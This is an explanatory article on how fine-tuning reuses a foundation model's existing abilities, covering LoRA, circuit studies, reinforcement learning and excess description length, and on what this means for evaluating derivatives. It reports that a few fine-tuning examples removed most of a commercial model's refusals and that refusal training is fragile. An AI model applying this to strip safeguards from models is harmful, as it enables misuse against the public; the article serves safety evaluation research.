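# Why fine-tuning can repurpose a foundation model's existing capabilities, and what that means for evaluating derivative models

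## What are foundation models, fine-tuning and derivative models?

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once, at great expense, on a broad range of text, images or other data. Other people then adapt it to many uses. The network's abilities are in its weights, the billions of numbers it multiplies its inputs by at each step of a calculation. A language model with seven billion weights, at two bytes each, fills a file of about 14 gigabytes. Anyone with that file and a suitable computer can run, copy or change the model.

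Changing a model costs far less than building one, so a hospital that wants a model to summarise patient notes will usually take an existing model and train it a little further on its own examples. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the result is a derivative model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of 1.86 million models on the public repository Hugging Face, describes foundation models as broadly capable models that take great resources to make and are specialised through later modifications.

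### From predicting text to answering requests

Language models acquire most of their abilities in pretraining. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of 4.6. The training algorithm then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats the process on more text. A network can learn some chemistry this way, without anyone programming it in, because knowing chemistry makes chemistry textbooks easier to predict.

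This stage produces a pretrained model, which continues text. Given a request for a recipe, it may write the recipe, or it may treat the request as a forum post and write the next comment. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a gap between predicting the next token and following instructions helpfully and harmlessly. Developers close this gap with a second, much smaller stage of training on example conversations and on people's judgements of the model's answers. The model also learns to refuse during this stage, because developers include dangerous requests with polite refusals as the desired answers, and raters mark harmful answers down. Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model that Qi and colleagues tested, learned to refuse in this way.

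The assistant that the public uses is already a fine-tuned model. It learned to refuse some requests late in its development, through the same kind of training that anyone with access to the weights can apply again.

### What fine-tuning optimises

In supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuner supplies the answers. The dataset holds *m* examples, each with a system prompt *s* (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), a user's message *u* and a target answer *a*. Qi and colleagues write the task as:

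$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights of the original model and Δθ for the change to them. Fine-tuning seeks the Δθ that makes the target answers as probable as possible, given their prompts. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so this is the same penalty as in pretraining, but counted only on the answers and over far less text.

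The formula has no term for anything outside the dataset. If all *m* examples concern tax law, the sum does not depend on whether the new weights still produce a refusal when someone asks for a weapon. The formula also does not penalize moving far from θ. In practice, the search starts at θ and makes only a few passes over a small dataset, which tends to keep Δθ small.

Reinforcement learning does not use target answers. The model generates several answers to a prompt, and a scorer rates each one with a number. The scorer may be a second model that the developer trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, or a program that checks whether code runs or a sum is correct. The update raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. Many developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Reinforcement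 learning can reward good answers only if the model sometimes produces them, whereas training on written targets can move a model toward text it would almost never have produced.

### LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store several extra numbers for each weight it adjusts. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, avoids most of this extra memory use by freezing the original weight matrices and training a small correction to some of them.

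In models of about seven billion weights, a common size for a weight matrix W is 4096 rows by 4096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. A rank-8 LoRA update adds two thin matrices: A, with 8 rows and 4096 columns, and B, with 4096 rows and 8 columns. Each has 32,768 entries, so the fine-tuner trains 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the number in W. The product BA is the same size as W, and the layer now computes with W + BA instead of W. B usually starts as all zeros, so training begins from exactly the original model.

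LoRA trains fewer parameters because it restricts the correction it can make to W. A reduces the layer's 4096 inputs to eight numbers, and B maps those eight to 4096 outputs. However long training lasts, the correction can depend on only eight combinations of the inputs. After training, the fine-tuner can publish A and B as a small separate file, called an adapter, or permanently add BA to W. If BA is added to W, the derivative has the same size and shape as the original, and its file format doesn't show that LoRA was used.

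### Capability, propensity and safeguard

Suppose a model has learned a good deal of chemistry. It clearly explains to a student why two household cleaners give off a toxic gas when mixed, but refuses to help someone else poison a relative.

The model's chemistry knowledge is a capability, meaning something it can do under some prompt or after a small amount of training, whether or not it normally does so. Its tendency to help the student and turn away the poisoner is a propensity, meaning what it tends to do when someone asks it for something or leaves it to act on its own. A safeguard is anything meant to stop harmful use. Training the model to refuse is a safeguard that works by shaping a propensity. A filter on the company's server that blocks messages about poisons before they reach the model is also a safeguard, but it is not part of the model's weights.

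A model's capabilities, its tendency to refuse and the filter a company adds can easily vary separately. A refusal is poor evidence about capability, since a model that can't answer a toxicology question may return the same sentence as one that can. A person who runs a copy of the weights at home does not get the company's filter. An evaluator who reports that a model "is safe" may have measured a lack of capability, a tendency to refuse or the effect of a filter, and further training may not affect these in the same way.

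### Kinds of derivative

A derivative's parent is usually called its "base model", but the term has two meanings. On Hugging Face, the "base model" metadata field records whatever model the uploader started from. Developers also put "Base" in the names of models that have only been pretrained. Both uses occur in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the metadata field to identify parents and also lists a model named Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The two meanings conflict in a model family described in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B is a pretrained model. Fine-tuning turned it into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which follows instructions, and another user then compressed the Instruct version. The compressed copy's "base model" is therefore the Instruct version, which is not a base model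 in the other sense. Two clearer terms avoid this confusion. A *pretrained model* has had no training to follow instructions or refuse requests. An *original model* is whatever a given fine-tuner started from, and it is usually an assistant that already refuses some requests.

Technically, any change to a model's weights makes a derivative model. Fine-tuning, with or without LoRA, is the most familiar way to make one. Regulators set their own thresholds for when a modified model counts as a new one.

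Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. It usually involves no new training and changes the weights very little. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a tool for tracing a model's parentage, compared a roughly four-bit copy of the model Mistral-7B with its full-precision parent. The cosine similarity between their weights was 0.998, where 1 means that the weights point in the same direction. The similarity with an unrelated model of the same shape was 0.003.

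Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, again usually without training. One common recipe takes a shared parent B and several fine-tuned versions W₁, W₂ and so on, and computes

$$W = B + \sum_i \lambda_i (W_i - B)$$

Each bracket is what one round of fine-tuning changed, and each λ sets how much of that change to keep. With two versions and both λs at 0.5, the result is their average. Bin Adil and Aamir tested how well this arithmetic describes real merges by using sampled weights to recover the proportions. For one published merge whose method also drops parts of each change at random, they recovered the proportions to within 0.011. This matters for safety testing because merging is easy, and a merged model can combine changes that nobody has tested together.

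Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student often starts from an existing model's weights, in which case it is an ordinary fine-tuned derivative of that model. It learns behaviour from the teacher but takes none of the teacher's weights. Bin Adil and Aamir note that comparing weights cannot detect the link between student and teacher, so much of a distilled model's behaviour can come from a model that its file does not identify.

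### Downloaded weights and fine-tuning services

There are two ways to get access to a model for fine-tuning. The first is to download it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters are publicly available for download. Most models called "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers don't release the training data or training pipeline. A company cannot take back a model it has published, though it can publish a closed model later. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the controls a developer loses over each downloaded copy, including the ability to monitor its use, revoke access and update its safeguards.

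Not everyone who has the file can retrain the model. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune. One version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Hugging Face's *Models* page has 763 billion weights, which at two bytes each would fill about 1.5 terabytes. LoRA reduces the number of weights that a fine-tuner trains, but the frozen weights still have to fit in memory.

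The second way is a company's fine-tuning service. The customer uploads a dataset, the company trains the model on its own machines, and the customer gets access to the modified model but not its weights. The company can inspect the dataset, monitor how customers use the model and switch it off. These controls help, but they did not prevent Qi and colleagues from removing most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's service with ten examples. The two routes can also overlap. According to Hugging Face (2026), the American startup Thinking Machines built the model options for its fine-tuning service, Tinker, entirely on open weights.

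By February 2026, Hugging Face held roughly 624,000 derivatives with a recorded parent. This count comes from a family tree of 685,139 models that Wei and colleagues reconstructed from the site's metadata, excluding the 61,386 with no parent. Adapters were the largest group, at 270,177. The true total must be higher. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that more than 60% of the site's models document no parent, and some of those surely have one. The site has also grown, from about 2.6 million models in total in February to 3.2 million in late October. At that time, four of the thirty models on the first page of its trending list had names indicating that someone had removed the model's refusals.

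Hardly any of these models can have had the scrutiny that a large developer gives its own releases, so it matters which properties carry over from the original model. The safety documentation template in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) includes a warning that safety properties "do not automatically transfer" to derivatives. Toh and Jain go further, arguing that an evaluation of the original provides little information about its derivatives. However, the experiments they cite are about removing refusals. They are good evidence that a measurement of a model's propensities can become outdated, but much weaker evidence that a measurement of its capabilities can.

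Further training may redirect abilities that the original model already had or add new ones. Tests of the original can only find abilities that are already there, so how much we can learn from them about the changed model depends a good deal on which of these happens.

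## What changes inside a model when it is fine-tuned?

Two models can compute the same answers in different ways, so researchers can't tell from behaviour alone whether fine-tuning redirected an old ability or built a new one. They therefore study the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from its input and passes to the next. Researchers can find out which parts of the network produce a given answer by reading, altering or deleting these activations.

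In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argued that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a small transformation, which they called a wrapper, on top of them.

### The wrapper account

To test this idea, Jain and colleagues needed a definition of capability that does not depend on the model's final answer. They split each input *x* into a part that identifies the task and a part, *x*<sub>d</sub>, that holds the material to work on. A model M has a capability C if, for every input that calls for C, there is some layer *l* where

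$$\mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f_C(x_d)$$

Here *f*<sub>C</sub>(*x*<sub>d</sub>) is the correct result and Read<sub>l</sub> is a linear readout, meaning a weighted sum of that layer's activations. Under this definition, a model can have a capability that never shows in its output, as long as a linear readout recovers the correct result from an intermediate layer. The definition also covers only a stated range of inputs. For example, an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in eight bits.

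Fine-tuning can build on an old capability *f* by applying a further function *g* to its result, written *g* ∘ *f*. The capability is strongly relevant to the new task if some *g* ∘ *f* gives correct answers across the whole task, and weakly relevant if it does so only on the fine-tuning examples. For a model that has to continue a film review in the same tone, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant. Spotting negative words is only weakly relevant, because a reviewer who writes "definitely not bad" may go on to praise the film. When *f* is weakly relevant, Jain and colleagues call *g* a "wrapper", which they could often trace to particular neurons or layers in the second half of the network.

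### The counting experiment

Jain and colleagues' main experiment used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and strings of letters generated by a formal grammar. The models first learned several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs. In the most uneven version, 99.9% of the counting training was on the letter *a* and 0.1% on *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned the models to count *b*. In one version of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*.

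This regularity allows a shortcut. The string *abcbab* has two *a*'s and three *b*'s. The old capability gives *f* = 2, and the wrapper *g*(*n*) = *n* + 1 turns this into the correct answer, 3. A model that works this way gets every fine-tuning example right without counting *b*'s. It fails on the string *aaaab*, where *f* = 4 and the wrapper gives 5, but the correct answer is 1.

Models with little practice on *b* during pretraining did well on test strings that kept the regularity and badly on strings that broke it. Models that had practised *b* more often learned to count it properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning strings also broke the regularity.

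Jain and colleagues then looked for the old ability inside the models that had taken the shortcut. They searched for the neurons whose removal most improved counting of *a*. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, which keeps each training step small, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored performance on the old task and worsened it on the new one. They also fitted linear probes, which are simple formulas for predicting a quantity from a layer's activations, and these could still recover the number of *a*'s. The test strings did not keep the number of *a*'s at one less than the number of *b*'s, so the probes were not just inferring it from the number of *b*'s.

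Researchers examined attention, meaning which positions in the text a model draws information from, in a transformer whose program for counting *a*'s they had written directly into the weights with a tool called Tracr. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate to count *b*'s, the model still attended to the *a*'s.

The last test was reverse fine-tuning, which means training the fine-tuned model on its original task again. The model recovered the old ability in roughly 100 to 1,000 steps when that ability was strongly relevant to the new task, and in about 3,000 when it was weakly relevant. A control model, which had learned to count *b* in its initial training and now had to learn to count *a*, needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only with the larger of two learning rates. The fast recovery in the strongly relevant case is clear evidence that the ability had survived. In the weakly relevant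 case, recovery took only about a third fewer steps than the control, which suggests that the ability was harder to get back, though still easier than learning it from scratch.

Pruning and reverse fine-tuning provide stronger evidence than attention patterns and probes because they change the model and measure what it then does. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, caution that attention patterns are often misleading and that probes detect correlations, which may not be causal.

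The learning rate also matters. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned at a tenth and a hundredth of the average pretraining rate. At the larger rate, probes recovered the old count less well when the old ability was only weakly relevant, and the Tracr model's attention moved away from *a* when the data did not contain the shortcut. One should therefore expect wrappers from fine-tuning at a low learning rate, though a higher rate can change the underlying computation.

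### Stories without plot twists

Counting letters is very different from writing English, so Jain and colleagues repeated the test on small language models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple short stories. The models first learned to write stories with requested features, such as foreshadowing or a plot twist. The researchers then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists, using three recipes and two learning rates, and finally trained them to write twists again. The control model's pretraining data contained no twists. The researchers used a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to estimate the share of stories that contained a twist.

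| Fine-tuning used to remove twists | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, larger learning rate | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtering and randomisation, larger rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtering and "mix and match", larger rate | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Filtering, smaller rate | 69% | 88% | 75% | 94% |
| Filtering and randomisation, smaller rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
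| Filtering and "mix and match", smaller rate | 50% | 81% | 62% | 81% |
| Control: no twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Filtering alone hardly worked, since 44% or 69% of the stories still had twists. The two models with randomisation started at 12%, the same as a model never trained on twists, so a tester who only read their stories would have concluded that the ability was gone. After thirty steps of training, they reached 56% and 44%, compared with 31% for the control.

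The control had caught up by 3,000 steps, so the evidence that the ability survived comes from how fast the fine-tuned models relearned it, with hardly any from their final performance. The figures are also noisy. Nearly all are close to multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on a small number of stories. The training loss (the penalty for poor predictions) is firmer evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

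### How few numbers fine-tuning needs

If fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities that a model already has, a description of the adjustment should be short. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how short. Instead of letting training change all D weights of a model freely, they let it choose only *d* numbers, and used a fixed random projection P to spread those numbers across all the weights:

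$$\theta^D = \theta_0^D + P(\theta^d)$$

Here θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights. The researchers then looked for the smallest *d*, written *d*<sub>90</sub>, that reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score. If full fine-tuning gets 85% of answers right, the target is 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%.

RoBERTa-Large, a Facebook model with about 355 million weights, needed 207 trainable numbers to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. It needed 774 for a similar task with pairs of questions and about a hundred times as much training data. The smaller model BERT-Base needed 1,608 and 8,030 for the same two tasks. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measured this count, *d*<sub>90</sub>, on six tasks every 10,000 updates. It kept falling during pretraining, although pretraining included none of those tasks.

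A list of 207 numbers takes up less than a kilobyte, which is far too little to hold a working knowledge of English, so nearly everything the fine-tuned model uses to compare sentences must come from the pretrained weights. However, a model can get half the answers right on a yes-or-no question by guessing, so 90% of the full score is easier to reach than it sounds. The random projection also changes weights throughout the network, so a change that can be described with few numbers could still alter the computation in many places.

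### Circuits before and after fine-tuning

A more direct way to see whether the computation changes is to find the components that carry out one task, known as a circuit, and look for them again after fine-tuning. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) mapped a circuit in Llama-7B, a pretrained model from Meta. In their task, the model reads a description of the objects in seven boxes ("The apple is in box F") and must then say what one of the boxes contains. The circuit consists of 72 attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. When the researchers replaced the output of each remaining head with its average, the circuit matched the full model's accuracy of 66%. The circuit's heads find the position of the right box in the text, pass that position along and fetch the object there.

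Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads, with no adjustment, in three fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Full model | The 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Arithmetic training made the models better at tracking what was in each box, and the original circuit still accounted for most of their performance. When the researchers copied the output of the object-fetching heads from an arithmetic-trained model into Llama-7B, Llama-7B's accuracy rose to match. The two models' activations were still interchangeable. But the circuit had grown. A new search in the arithmetic-trained models found 175 heads, including roughly all of the original 72, and the added heads did the same jobs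 as the old ones. Prakash and colleagues point out that they studied one task and three fine-tuned models.

The task is also one that Llama-7B could already do fairly well. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that choosing such a task makes researchers more likely to find an existing mechanism. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights on mathematical tasks that the original models did badly, such as finding least common multiples. Most of the components in each circuit stayed the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did, mainly in the middle layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had formed new circuits.

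Their measure probably exaggerates the rewiring somewhat. A connection counts as part of the circuit if it scores above a cut-off, so a small shift in its score can add or remove it. Both studies found that fine-tuning largely preserves the components, but they differ on how much it changes the connections between them. This is probably because the original models differed in how well they could do the task.

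Fine-tuning seems to leave facts stored where they were in the model. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-following version. They ran each model on a false statement, replaced some of its activations with those from a matching true statement, and recorded where in the model the swap pushed its verdict towards "true". The maps of these locations in the two models had correlations of 0.98 or more. Activations from the pretrained model nearly always worked in the instruction-following one, but activations moved the other way often failed. Training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones.

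Du and colleagues also compared directions, which are patterns of activations that researchers can add to a model to push it towards a behaviour. The truthfulness direction was much the same in the pretrained and instruction-following models, but the refusal direction differed, and the pretrained model's version had little effect in the instruction-following one. This fits with developers adding refusal late in training, which is part of why it is fragile.

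### Learning from rewards and learning from written answers

In all these studies except Du and colleagues' work on fully trained assistants, the fine-tuners supplied target texts. Reinforcement learning trains a model only on its own answers, so it should rely more on abilities the model already has.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this with arithmetic puzzles in which arbitrary symbols replace the numbers. In some puzzles, the model must find the result of a series of steps, which is easiest to do by working forward. In others, it is given the result and must find the starting number, which is easiest to do by working backward. They used supervised fine-tuning to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model, one or both methods, then trained it on longer puzzles with reinforcement learning.

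Models that had learned only the forward method levelled off at about 60% accuracy, and those that had learned only the backward method at about 50%. Before reinforcement learning, models that had learned both picked between them at random. Reinforcement learning taught them which method suited which puzzle, and their accuracy rose to at least 95%. They also carried out each method more accurately on the harder puzzles. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method appear. The experiment used one small model on an artificial task, trained for at most 1,000 steps, so it doesn't rule out new methods in longer training runs.

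In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied models that other groups had trained to reason at length. They built hybrids in which a pretrained model writes the answer while its reasoning-trained descendant runs alongside. Where the two disagree about the next token, the hybrid adds one of 5 to 15 directions to the pretrained model's activations. Each direction prompts one type of reasoning step, such as checking a result. If the pretrained model already has the necessary skills, the hybrid should recover most of the descendant's advantage.

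For four models trained with reinforcement learning, steering the pretrained model closed about 76% of its gap with the fine-tuned model on average. For models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, it closed about 11%. On a test of school mathematics, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights scored about 69%. Steering raised its score to 95.5%, close to the 97.2% scored by the version fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. When the steering directions were fitted to a version trained on written reasoning, the pretrained model reached only 78.4%, while that version scored 97.6%.

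Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitating a stronger model changes the skills themselves. Random directions made the hybrids worse than the pretrained model, so an arbitrary disturbance does not explain the gains. The claim about imitation is less secure because, as the researchers acknowledge, the low figure could also mean that their method failed to find good directions for models trained that way.

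There is evidence that a model trained to imitate another model's reasoning also reuses representations it already had. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. This model often backtracks: it stops, writes something like "Wait" and tries another approach. The researchers computed a direction from the original Llama model's activations. Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack more, but adding it to the original model's did not cause any backtracking.

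Fine-tuning had connected an existing representation to a new behaviour, so the ability to backtrack was neither entirely old nor entirely new. The direction was only part of the mechanism, since it was also active in many places where the model did not backtrack, and the study covers a single reasoning model. Steering the original model along this direction would not have revealed the backtracking, so testers who use this method can miss behaviour that fine-tuning later builds on an existing representation.

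### Which weights change

Reinforcement learning also changes fewer of a model's weights than supervised fine-tuning does. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread over almost every matrix in the network. When the researchers repeated the training and allowed only those weights to change, they got nearly the same model. They suggest that reinforcement learning changes fewer weights mainly because it trains the model on text close to what it would already write, which requires less adjustment.

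Part of this pattern comes from rounding, because many changes to weights are too small to store. Most developers store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If training adds 0.001 to a weight of 1, the stored value does not change. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, accounted for this format and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the unchanged weights began to change too. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) also identifies the learning rate as the main factor. The training algorithm has an effect as well. In *Do We Need Adam?* (2026), a simple method called SGD changed far fewer weights than the more common AdamW.

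Where the visible changes fall is not random, however. Zhu and colleagues compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data. In one layer that they examined closely, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, where chance would give 37% to 47%. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, showed that one can predict useful locations before training starts. For each weight *i* they calculated the Fisher information F<sub>i</sub>, which measures how much the model's own output probabilities respond to a small change in that weight. They proved that the average push *g*<sub>i</sub> that training gives the weight obeys

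$$|g_i| \le S\sqrt{F_i}$$

where S depends on the training signal and is the same for every weight. A weight that hardly affects the model's output can therefore receive only a small push in any one step. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, Zhang and colleagues trained only the 0.1% with the highest Fisher information, and this gave 85% of the improvement in mathematics that came from training all of them. The calculation of F uses no rewards, so the original model does a good deal to determine where reinforcement learning will act.

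Fine-tuning can change what a network represents even when its weights or activations change little. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks. The activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. Chopra then passed them through a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of more interpretable features, most of them inactive at any moment. The similarity of these features fell as low as 0.557 in a late layer, and some of the features that switched on or off had no connection to the task.

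The contrast partly reflects how the tool works. A feature counts as inactive until its signal passes a threshold, so a slight shift can switch it on or off. Chopra also did not show that the disturbed features changed the model's behaviour. Still, the result means that a similarity of 0.96 between two models' activations is weak evidence that they will behave alike.

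## Does fine-tuning bring out an ability or teach a new one?

Mapping a circuit takes a lot of work for each task and model. Most evaluators have only test scores from before and after fine-tuning, and they can't tell from those scores where an improvement came from.

A hypothetical test has yes-or-no chemistry questions that must be answered in an unexplained code, X or Y. One model can answer the questions correctly in plain English but hasn't learned the code, and another has learned no chemistry. Both give each letter a probability of one half and score about 50%. After fine-tuning on thousands of answered questions, both might score 95%. The first model needed only enough examples to learn which letter meant yes, while the second had to learn the chemistry.

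The difference matters for safety because it affects how much data and computing power someone needs to make a dangerous derivative. If the model already has an ability, someone with a few examples and little computing power may be able to bring it out. Otherwise, they need data that contains the ability and enough training for the model to learn it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and proposes a way to measure the difference.

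A score taken only at the end of training can also miss an ability that appeared earlier and then faded. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, repeatedly tested models that match images with text during fine-tuning. In one test, the caption described a bird's features without naming the species. On birds outside the training set, one model did best on this test after about 20 passes through the data, but its recognition of species names in the training domain kept improving until pass 60. Someone who tested only the later version would have underestimated what training had produced. Onda and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can give a model abilities beyond its pretrained state. But they infer this from a rise in scores, which could mean either that training taught those abilities or that it made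 existing ones easier to use.

### Excess description length

Donoway and colleagues start from the penalty that training already computes. With logarithms to base 2 instead of natural logarithms, the penalty comes out in bits, and a correct answer that the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 bit. They record the penalty on each label just before the model trains on it and add these up. They then subtract *n*, the number of labels, times the final model's average penalty on unseen test questions:

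$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta_{i-1};\, x_i, y_i) \;-\; n\, L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a question, *y*<sub>i</sub> is its label, ℓ is the penalty, θ<sub>i−1</sub> are the weights after training on the first *i* − 1 examples, and θ* are the final weights. The result is the excess description length, or EDL.

The name comes from data compression. In this setting, a sender has the questions and the answers, and a receiver has only the questions. Both have identical copies of the original model and have agreed on a training procedure. The sender encodes the first answer using the model's probabilities, so answers with higher probability take fewer bits. The receiver decodes it, both train their copies on it, and the copies stay identical. They repeat this for every answer. By the end, the receiver has rebuilt the fine-tuned model without receiving any weights,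 and the number of bits sent equals the sum in the formula. Encoding new answers of the same kind with the final model would still take some bits, and the formula subtracts these. The remainder is the information that went into improving the model's predictions.

Suppose fine-tuning uses 100 yes-or-no labels, and the penalty per label starts at 1 bit, the level of guessing, and ends at 0.1 bits. If the penalty drops to 0.1 bits after five examples, the penalties total 5 × 1 + 95 × 0.1 = 14.5 bits. The final model's penalties on 100 new labels would total 100 × 0.1 = 10 bits, so the EDL is 14.5 − 10 = 4.5 bits. If the penalty instead falls evenly over all 100 examples, it averages 0.55 bits and totals 55 bits, so the EDL is about 45 bits. The EDL is ten times larger in the second case, although the scores before and after fine-tuning are the same in both.

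The low figure fits an ability the model already had, and the high figure fits one it had to learn. Donoway and colleagues distinguish the two by how the EDL per example changes as the dataset grows, not by a set number of bits. When training brings out an existing ability, the model learns most of what it needs from a few examples and less from each further one, so the EDL per example falls from the start. When training teaches something new, it can rise at first.

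One of the paper's simplified models shows why EDL per example rises. A task consists of K separate facts, each training example covers one of them at random, and the model being trained can use a fact only after seeing it. Early in training, it can apply what it has learned to only a small part of the test. As it sees more of the facts, each example contributes more to its predictions, until most new examples repeat facts it has already seen. EDL per example peaks at about 1.79 times K examples. The table applies the paper's formula to fifty facts, with the same penalties of 1 bit and 0.1 bits, and compares the result with the case where five examples are enough.

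| Number of training labels | EDL per label if five examples are enough | EDL per label if there are fifty facts to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 90 | 0.05 bits | 0.27 bits |
| 500 | 0.009 bits | 0.09 bits |

Measuring EDL only at ten labels would be misleading. By then, the model with fifty facts to learn has learned hardly anything, and its penalty on test questions is still about 0.84 bits. It has therefore absorbed less than 1 bit in total, compared with 4.5 bits for the other model. A low EDL is informative only alongside the improvement it came with.

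### What the measure can and cannot show

Learning the answer format can look like bringing out an ability. If every target answer begins "The answer is", a model soon learns to predict those words, and its total penalty drops quickly even without any knowledge of the subject. The EDL per example may then fall early and rise later, when the model starts to learn the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the penalty on the answer itself, or teaching the format before measuring.

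The training procedure also affects the result. A very low learning rate spreads learning over more examples, which could make an existing ability look new, so comparisons should use the same procedure throughout. The test penalty is also an average over all test questions. Lowering it by 1 bit on 1% of them adds only about 0.01 bits to the average improvement, so an evaluator could easily miss a narrow dangerous ability without testing it separately.

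EDL measures how much a model's predictions improve, but not whether the improvement comes from understanding or from a superficial pattern. A low EDL also doesn't prove that the model already had the ability, because a simple new rule may take only a few bits to learn. One way to check the method is to shuffle the labels at random, which leaves nothing general to learn, so the EDL should be close to zero. So far, the method applies only to supervised fine-tuning.

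*Bits That Count*, the companion paper from 2026, tested the measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance.

Donoway and colleagues describe some of these experiments, which used several families of models with 1 to 14 billion weights. The most persuasive one kept the task the same and varied what the model had learned beforehand. Teaching a model a skill in advance, such as multiplication in a different notation, reduced the information it needed for the later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. It also changed the EDL pattern from the one for teaching a new ability to the one for bringing out an existing one. Because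 the task stayed the same, its difficulty can't explain these differences, as it could in a comparison between tasks.

A LoRA adapter also seems to hold less when it brings out an ability than when it teaches a new one. Adapters did markedly worse than full fine-tuning once they had to absorb more than about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained number when bringing out an ability, but only above about 1 bit when teaching one. At 1 bit each, the 65,536 numbers in a rank-8 adapter for one matrix would hold 8 kilobytes. Donoway and colleagues have no theory that explains these limits.

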